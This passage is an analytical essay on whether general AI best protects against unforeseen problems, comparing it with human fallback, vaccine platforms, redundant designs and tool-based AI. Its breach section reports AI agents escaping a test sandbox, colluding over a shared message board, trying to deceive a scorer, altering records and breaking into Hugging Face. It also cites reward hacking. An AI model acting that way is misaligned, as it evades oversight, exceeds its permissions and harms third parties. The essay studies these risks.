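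A better test would use problems written after the developers had finished training the model. OpenAI gives an informal example in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so much of it was probably familiar. In a proper test, the type of problem would also be secret, and the rules might change without warning partway through an ordinary task, as in the chess game where the rook starts to move like a bishop.

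The scoring should count losses as well as actions. Most mistakes in a puzzle game waste a few moves, but one bad experiment in a hospital or a power station could do more harm than solving the problem would do good. Some tasks should therefore allow only one attempt.

To be relevant to premise 4, the test would also need a comparison group of people with specialised tools and the same time and money. ARC Prize compared models with members of the public who had no tools. The test could surprise developers only once, because they could then train their next models on similar problems.

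## Alternatives to a general system: people, platforms and tools built on demand

Premise 4 is that nothing cheaper or safer than general AI gives the same protection against unlisted problems. A fair test compares general AI with the best arrangement people could maintain without it, which is rarely a specialised machine running by itself. The most familiar arrangement is for people to take over when the machine can't handle a problem.

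### People as the fallback

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet soon after it took off from New York. The checklist for losing both engines was written for a plane flying much higher, with more time to restart them. The crew finished only part of it before landing on the Hudson River, about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. All 155 people on board survived.

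People can serve as a fallback only if they are warned that something is wrong and have enough information to act. Their response can take seconds, or years if they first have to work out what is happening. They may also have lost the necessary skills by the time they need them.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators, who mostly watch a working machine and take over when it fails. But operators' skills and their memory of how the process works get worse without practice. They are also bad at watching for rare events, because their attention fades within about half an hour. The most reliable machines may therefore need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day still relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and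 that the next generation would not have that experience.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at that height with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The sensor problem was a known unknown, since Air France had already begun replacing the sensors. A crew with so little practice might do no better in an emergency that nobody had listed.

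Simulators help pilots keep up their skills, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training for such cases has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. This alternative therefore also relies heavily on general ability, which people already have.

Some problems also develop too fast for people to handle. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, argues that no high-frequency trading firm can stay profitable with many people checking its decisions, so staff may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

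A simple automatic stop can give people more time to respond to a problem, even one nobody foresaw. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, whatever the cause, and they did this four times in March 2020. But an automatic stop only helps where stopping is safe. A plane can't stop in mid-air, and Waymo's stationary cars blocked a fire engine.

### What people add to the worked example

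In the earlier worked example, specialised systems scored 100 on listed problems and 0 on unlisted ones, while a general system scored 90 and 60. Suppose people, as a fallback, raise the specialised systems' score on unlisted problems from 0 to h. The specialised systems' average score is then 100(1 − u) + hu, where u is again the share of problems that are unlisted.

At u = 0.30 the general system still scores 81. The result for specialised systems depends on how good the fallback is:

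| Score with people on unlisted problems (h) | Average at u = 0.30 | The general system leads if the unlisted share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1/7 |
| 20 | 76 | 1/5 |
| 40 | 82 | 1/3 |
| 60 | 88 | never |

With h at 40, specialised systems score 82 and the general system 81, and the general system leads only when more than a third of problems are unlisted. If the operators' skills then decay and h falls to 20, the general system leads again when the unlisted share is 0.30. Spending money to keep people in practice can therefore matter as much as better machines.

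The comparison slightly underrates the general system, because people could step in for it too. If they raised its score on unlisted problems from 60 to 75, it would average 85.5 at u = 0.30 and have the higher average whenever more than two-ninths of problems were unlisted. But people who relied on a general system for almost everything might get even less practice than the operators Bainbridge described.

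### A platform for new viruses

A platform is a set of methods and equipment that people can adapt to many problems of one kind. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, for example, use tiny droplets of fat to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. The cells follow the instructions to make a piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To make a vaccine against a new virus, developers can change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. They need the virus's genetic sequence and a good idea of which piece to copy.

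The platform's first large test was COVID-19:

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Researchers publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials | 198 |
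| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first results | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 18 December | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

The large trials took months because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. In the final analysis of the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with eight who received the vaccine.

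This timetable is a problem for premise 4. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. Gwern uses the law to argue against human oversight. If human checks take half the time needed for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. But the same law limits how much time a general AI could have saved on the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so designing it instantly would have saved two days out of nearly a year. To save more, the AI would have had to speed up manufacturing, the trials or the regulators' decisions.

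The design was so quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. By 2017 they had found a way to hold the spike protein of one such virus in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. For a less familiar virus, the design could be the slow step. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and still have no vaccine for it, so a system better at research might save far more time there.

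In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, proposed cutting the time from recognising a pandemic threat to having a vaccine ready for authorisation to 100 days. The G7 governments backed the goal that June. The plan is to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and to arrange trial sites, factories and regulatory procedures before an outbreak. Roughly 25 families are known to infect people, so planners can list them without knowing which virus will come next. Preparations for one member of a family may work for another.

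Faster vaccines could save many lives. A hundred days after the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus was published, countries had reported fewer than 200,000 deaths. By the time Britain authorised a vaccine, they had reported about 1.5 million. A vaccine authorised at a hundred days would not have prevented all the later deaths, because distributing it would have taken time.

Using the same platform doesn't guarantee success. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine for COVID-19, but it was only 48% effective in its main trial. Somebody also has to pay for a platform between emergencies. In August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. And like the immune system, the platform only covers one kind of surprise, so it wouldn't help with a failing power grid.

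### Parts that cover for one another

Another way to prepare is to give the parts of a system overlapping abilities. In *Evolutionary Mechanics*, Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011) tested this idea with simulated fleets of military vehicles. Each vehicle could do two types of task and divide its time between them. In some fleets, any two vehicles had either the same pair of tasks or no tasks in common. In others, two vehicles could also share just one task.

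Suppose a fleet has four vehicles that each work 10 hours a day, and tasks A, B, C and D normally take 10 hours each. In a fleet without partial overlap, two vehicles can each do A and B, and the other two can each do C and D. If A suddenly needs 15 hours and B only 5, the fleet can switch five hours from B to A. But if A needs 15 hours and C only 5, the fleet falls five hours short, because the vehicles with time to spare can't do A.

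An overlapping fleet has one vehicle for A and B, one for B and C, one for C and D, and one for D and A. It can meet the same demand if the D-and-A vehicle works only on A, the C-and-D vehicle works only on D, and the other two each split their time equally between their two tasks. This requires no extra vehicles, and no vehicle can do more than two tasks.

Whitacre and colleagues used a program that bred and selected fleets to suit ten scenarios, each with a different mix of demand, and then tested them on new scenarios. When demand shifted only within the expected pairs of tasks, the fleets without partial overlap often performed perfectly but occasionally very badly. The overlapping fleets often lost some performance, but their losses were less severe. When demand could shift between any two tasks, both kinds of fleet did worse, but the overlapping fleets performed substantially better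 than the others.

Reassigning vehicles is quicker than designing new ones. The overlapping fleets also improved faster when the program redesigned them for a new set of scenarios. Letting only a fifth of the fleet depart from the original design brought a considerable improvement.

A central planner would find it harder to calculate the best use of an overlapping fleet. In the simulations, vehicles took turns adjusting their own work. Overlapping fleets took longer to settle, but most of the benefit came early. The simulations left out the cost of designing new vehicles and the savings from buying many of the same type, so they don't show that overlap is cheaper in practice.

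These surprises were also fairly mild. The mix of demand was new, but every task was already on the list, and total demand always matched the fleet's capacity. Whitacre and colleagues suspect that no design would cope if conditions changed too much or too quickly. Their result shows that limited parts can be more adaptable together than separately, as when a hospital moves ward nurses with some intensive-care training to wherever patients need them. It does not show that a fleet could do a task for which it had no suitable vehicle.

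### Tools built on demand

When no existing tool fits a problem, people can build one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future in which AI systems do most of this work. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, clients use many different systems for tasks such as translating a document or designing an aircraft. Some of these systems develop new services.

Suppose an unfamiliar disease appears in wheat. Farmers send in samples and photographs. One service proposes a diagnostic tool, another builds it from the samples, and a third looks for cases where it fails. People decide whether to release it. The finished tool recognises the disease but can't redesign itself. If it makes mistakes on some farms, the development services use those cases to build a better version, which they test before sending it to every farm.

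Drexler contrasts this with the usual picture of AGI as a single agent that pursues goals, learns and modifies itself. He argues that such an agent would add risk but no useful capabilities. Keeping development separate from use lets people test a product before releasing it, and independent systems can compete to find one another's mistakes.

How quickly a tool can be built and put to use depends on the tool. GPT-6 Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze while it was playing, but a new pesticide would still need field trials. Someone also has to notice the problem and ask for help. In 1980 a service for studying seasonal ozone holes might have been easy to build, but nobody knew to request one. Services could look for strange patterns in data, but a person or system would still have to decide which ones were worth investigating.

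Drexler's model probably doesn't count as an alternative to general AI. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and says that "comprehensive" in the model's name means effectively the same as "general" in AGI. If an AGI agent could provide some service that his system couldn't, the system would not yet be comprehensive. The two are therefore equally capable by definition, though this doesn't show that anyone can build such a complete set of services.

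Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, describes general intelligence similarly as the process that discovers and builds narrow solutions. A system with a good ready-made answer for every situation would not need general intelligence. In unpredictable situations, a general process that proposes solutions and compares their results with the goal is more efficient. On this account, a general system can beat a specialist at the specialist's own task only by building a better specialist.

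Like a system that programs new specialists, a service that can build any tool is general as a whole. Drexler's model is therefore no objection to premise 4 if "general AI" includes such a service, but it is a serious one if the term means a single autonomous agent, because the model describes how a different arrangement could handle the same unforeseen problems.

Large language models have made the choice between general and specialised systems less clear-cut. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide most services, and argued that putting every ability into one agent would make it harder to build. But one model can now translate, summarise and write software, so a general model may be the cheapest starting point for many specialised tools. That doesn't mean the model has to choose its own goals or act without supervision.

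### The case for stopping short of general AI

Several writers have argued that we can do without general AI. Yampolskiy, for example, believes specialised systems could provide "most conceivable benefits". That may be right, but it doesn't answer the unknown-unknowns argument, which is about problems whose solutions nobody has yet conceived of.

Others who favour specialised AI concede that a self-improving general system could do more than any network of narrow ones, and that building many separate systems might be harder and cost more. They object that nobody knows how to control the general system, so its greater ability would not be a benefit. They could accept premise 4, that general AI gives better cover, and still reject the argument's conclusion because of premise 5.

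Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, makes a more practical case in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* He urges companies to build narrow tools for particular problems in areas such as science and medicine. He cites the models' errors and a study in which 95% of companies that had tried AI found little or no return. These are reasons to doubt how well the models of 2025 handled tasks specified in advance. Marcus also believes that AGI could change the world, and rejects it only as a near-term goal. One of his examples of successful specialisation is Waymo, but its cars needed more human help than was available during a power cut.

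The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* offers a bet that, given the same data and computing power, 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform one AGI at achieving a stated business or military objective. The bet would be harder to win if the judges chose the objective only after both sides had built their systems.

The most detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, calls for "Tool AI" that people can control. Aguirre worries most about AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, with more care for those that have two, and would let people combine these systems into larger ones. He accepts that the result could be general and highly capable, but wants people to supervise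 how its parts work together.

Aguirre would also require a justified numerical estimate of the probability that an autonomous system will exceed its limits. Programmers can already prove some simple properties mathematically. Such proofs would be useful for listed dangers. But a proof depends on a model of the system and its surroundings, so it may not hold if something outside the model changes.

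The chapter calls slower progress on curing diseases without AGI "a real cost", but argues that waiting is still better because people could build AGI later if they found a safe way to do it. On the unknown-unknowns argument, the danger of waiting is that a surprise might come first. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an unforeseen human-made catastrophe within a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 150 over 20 years. Waiting 20 years would add less than that to the risk unless general AI would have prevented every such catastrophe. This is only a rough guide, because Ord's figure already allows for people's efforts to reduce the risk and leaves out surprises that are serious but not existential.

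### Whether tools would stay tools

Gwern argues that AI would not stay restricted to tools. A tool gives advice for people to act on, while an agent acts on its own. Since an agent can also just give advice, it should be at least as capable as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Companies and armies that use agents would also save the time people spend approving decisions.

Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink. According to Gwern, grandmasters in early contests between human-computer teams chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, even mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing opening moves. But the rules of chess don't change, so we can learn little from these contests about what people can add when a situation is new.

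Gwern's argument about learning is more relevant to surprises. People usually learn faster when they can choose which data to collect. For example, researchers who check a trial's results as they come in may be able to end it early. People facing an unlisted problem often have no suitable data and must decide what to measure or test. A tool can suggest an experiment, but its users have to run it and report the results, which may take much longer than having an agent both suggest and run it.

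*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason to doubt that the boundary would hold. If people ask a tool for the best plan for dealing with a flood, using whatever resources they have, one of those resources is the AI itself. The best plan may therefore be to give it control of the pumps, and the tool could recommend this without any ambition of its own.

These arguments are about agency, which is different from generality. A trading program that buys and sells without approval is an agent, but it can only trade. Competition might replace every tool with a specialised agent without giving anyone a reason to build a general one. Gwern's economic argument is also only a forecast, like the claim that general AI is inevitable.

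The forecast does affect premise 4, because a safer alternative gives little protection if competitors soon abandon it. Aguirre's answer, in an interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast, includes legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. Drexler expects competitive pressure to be weaker for strategic decisions than for split-second ones, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. A trading firm may lose money every second it waits for human approval, but a health agency gains much less from approving a vaccine in a minute instead of a week if the factories need another month to make it.

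## The unanticipated problems that general AI itself creates

Premise 5 is that the benefit of having general AI to deal with unforeseen problems outweighs the harm it may do. People have already anticipated some of that harm, such as criminals using AI to write malicious software. But general AI may also cause problems that nobody has anticipated, because it can do things nobody planned for.

Ord's estimates of existential risk suggest that building general AI could do more harm than good. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a century and the total at 1 in 6, so all the other risks, including the unforeseen ones, add up to about 1 in 15. Even a general AI that removed all of them would remove less risk than Ord expects AI to add. But his figures are very uncertain, and they leave out lesser harms.

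### Testing a system with no stated scope

Engineers can test a metal rod because they know what it has to do. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a rod rated to carry a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures. A language model has no such rating, and people are still discovering entire classes of failure.

According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that trying to build a machine for every task has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe", because nobody can design tests of what such a system should be used for. Most of their paper is about the ideology behind AGI, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that.

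Tests can limit our estimate of a system's failure rate only on tasks like those tested. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below 3/n. After 3,000 tests, the limit is one in a thousand. But suppose a tenth of the tasks it is given in use are unlike any of the tests. It could fail all of those, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.

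A hospital can avoid the problem by using a general model for only one job, such as summarising letters, and testing it on that job. But the model then gives the hospital no protection against unanticipated problems, because the tests would not cover using it on them.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off engineering, scientific or social decisions. The name comes from "technical debt", the later work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. Supporters of general AI can answer that they have to put off some decisions, since nobody can design a test for a problem nobody has thought of. But people would then have to test the system during an emergency, or use it untested. Trials of a new use might need to be as long as those for the COVID-19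 vaccines.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better definition of AGI might reduce these problems. One proposal they discuss would grade AGI by level, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and set standards for specific risks. They still prefer many specific goals to a single general one. Specific goals are easier to test, but systems built only for them leave the gap that premise 2 describes.

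People also face situations that no examination covered. We manage this partly by limiting each person's authority and partly by drawing on long experience of how people go wrong. Developers could test an AI system's conduct, for example whether it stops when it can't finish a task without breaking a rule. Such a test has a clear standard even if the system's future tasks are unknown, but its designers still have to think of the kinds of misconduct to look for.

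### Solutions that nobody wanted

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train a system to earn a high score on something easier to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example of what researchers call reward hacking. An AI agent in a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

A system that searches more widely is more likely to find such tricks. Suppose one plan in a thousand does harm that the score doesn't count, and scores higher than any harmless plan. A weak system that compares 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. A strong system that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one, and will carry it out if it simply picks the highest score. The weak system is safer only because it considers fewer plans, which means it also misses most of the good ones.

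The ability to find unforeseen solutions can also produce unforeseen harm, which makes it hard to keep the benefit and remove the danger. The engineers who saved the crew of Apollo 13 used plastic bags and cardboard in a way nobody had intended, and breaking into a computer also means using something in a way its makers didn't intend. Developers can forbid the harmful methods they think of, but a system built to find unforeseen solutions may find a harmful one they missed. To be safe, the system needs aims that lead it to reject harmful methods even when nobody has forbidden them. Without such aims, making it more capable can leave people worse off.

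### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It expected each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer without open internet access. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service that had flaws nobody knew about.

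OpenAI's post and OpenAI's longer technical report describe how the problem developed:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the shared service, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
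| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff began repairs, but the leaders in charge did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, then broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

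METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to investigate, along with one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. The report attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

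The agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test scored them. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

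Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong and left the message board without taking part. One held back at first, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to.

METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7–13 July, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or its response. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though METR says its report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

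Probably only part of this was an unknown unknown. OpenAI had anticipated an escape, since it designed its controls to prevent unauthorised internet access, but it probably had not anticipated that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would cooperate. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few separate escapes. She was also wrong about how much the agents communicated, what they wanted, how willing they were to risk their own tasks to help others, and how hard they would try to alter the records of what they had done.

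By late May, though, someone at OpenAI had seen both the messages and the internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. As with the satellite's low ozone readings, the evidence existed before the people who needed it understood what it meant.

The agents' generality seems to have contributed to the problem. A program that only scans software for weaknesses could not have read a paper about its own test, guessed how the scoring worked, or divided up the research with hundreds of others. The agents used these abilities to create an unforeseen problem, though the same abilities would be valuable for solving one.

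The breach is weaker evidence about products with safeguards. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, its standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Even that reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break out without safeguards, cutting that rate by a factor of 100 would still leave 10, and a single agent started the main message board in July.

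OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and they may be worse at spotting kinds it hasn't seen yet.

Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal judgement, and nobody can reliably measure that distance. Her observation that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people is easier to assess, and more worrying. If they had tried harder, OpenAI might have taken longer to find them.

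### Systems that fail together

If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one general model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)* describes an earlier result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

Using models from several companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42%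 and 13%.

Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. If this pattern continues, the models that people most want to use will be the least useful as backups for one another.

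Shared errors also make it harder for one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of another model, this overrated the models that were less accurate than the one supplying the answers, because their mistakes counted as correct whenever that model had made the same ones.

In another simulation, 20 firms hired for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20% had none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so we can't attribute the whole difference to shared mistakes.

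*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* looked at forecasting, which is closer to the problem of surprises. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes these figures less reliable.

A simple formula shows why correlation matters for a backup. If each of two systems fails on a share p of surprises, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share on which both fail is

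p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 0.1 and the failures are independent, adding a second system cuts the share of unsolved surprises from 10% to 1%. With the same p and a ρ of 0.6, the share falls only to 6.4%.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* warns that models can agree often without depending on one another. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Even if chance alone decides which questions of each type they miss, they will be right or wrong together 82% of the time, because the same questions are hard for both. If all the questions were equally hard and each model still scored 50% overall, chance would make them right or wrong together only half the time.

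The reason both systems fail matters when we compare general AI with the alternatives, though it makes little difference to someone who needs a backup. If a problem is hard for everyone, a varied group of people and machines may also fail, but if AI models fail because they learned from much the same text, a group with other sources of knowledge has a better chance. Such a group benefits from variety, as a population of bacteria does when some of its cells stay dormant.

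Specialised systems can also fail together, as identical driverless cars might in rare weather, but a flaw in a general model can affect more kinds of work. However, its developers can repair every copy with one update if the first failure leaves them able to do so.

### Dangers from specialised AI

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a model with powerful biological abilities could help someone develop a new weapon even if it could do little else. Narrow systems could also carry out damaging cyberattacks. Avoiding general AI would therefore not make AI safe.

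The effect on premise 5 depends on what people would build without general AI. If they would build the dangerous biology model either way, its harm doesn't affect the comparison. If general AI would replace that model, we should subtract the avoided harm from H. If general AI would make such a weapon easier for more people to develop, we should add the extra harm to H.

Transformer accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI. The July breach suggests that a milder loss of control can happen before AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, although it had done poorly on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

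### Bostrom on order and timing

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) makes the main argument for accepting some of the risk. He argues that a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could reduce other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it without that help and then still face the risk from superintelligence.

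Suppose superintelligence and another technology each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from the other technology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If it comes second, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. But developing superintelligence second can be less risky if the delay gives people time to make it safer. If the other technology has only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the delay halves the risk from superintelligence to 5%, the total is about 8%.

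Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Bostrom considers only people alive now, who will all die eventually without some great advance in medicine. If a person has 40 years left and success would give them 400, then on expected years of life alone, it would be worth accepting up to a 90% chance of immediate death. Death is a known problem, so this is not a case of preparing for the unforeseen. In a note on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he also set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk, and that an overall judgement would have to include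 such factors.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects even as one of the people whose interests Bostrom counts, because at 58 he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though its author calls any such estimate very speculative. The model also implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so leaving the timing to whoever builds the system first could mean deploying it too early.

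A pause before deployment would help only if people could use it to find out whether the system was safe, and testing can itself be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

### The worked example with harm included

The earlier worked example left out harm caused by the general system. With 30% of problems unlisted, the general system led specialised systems alone by 11 points per problem. If it causes more than 11 points of extra harm per problem on average, it is the worse choice.

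Adding people changes the limit:

| Comparison | Specialised systems | General system | Extra harm that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has help from people | 70 | 81 | 11 |
| People help only the specialised systems | 82 | 81 | There is no gain to cancel |
| People help both | 82 | 85.5 | 3.5 |

The last two rows use the earlier figures for people who are in good practice.

Suppose the general system causes one disaster in every 400 problems, and each disaster does 2,000 points of damage. The expected harm is then 5 points per problem. The general system would still be better than specialised systems working alone. But it would be worse than specialised systems helped by people, even if people helped it too.
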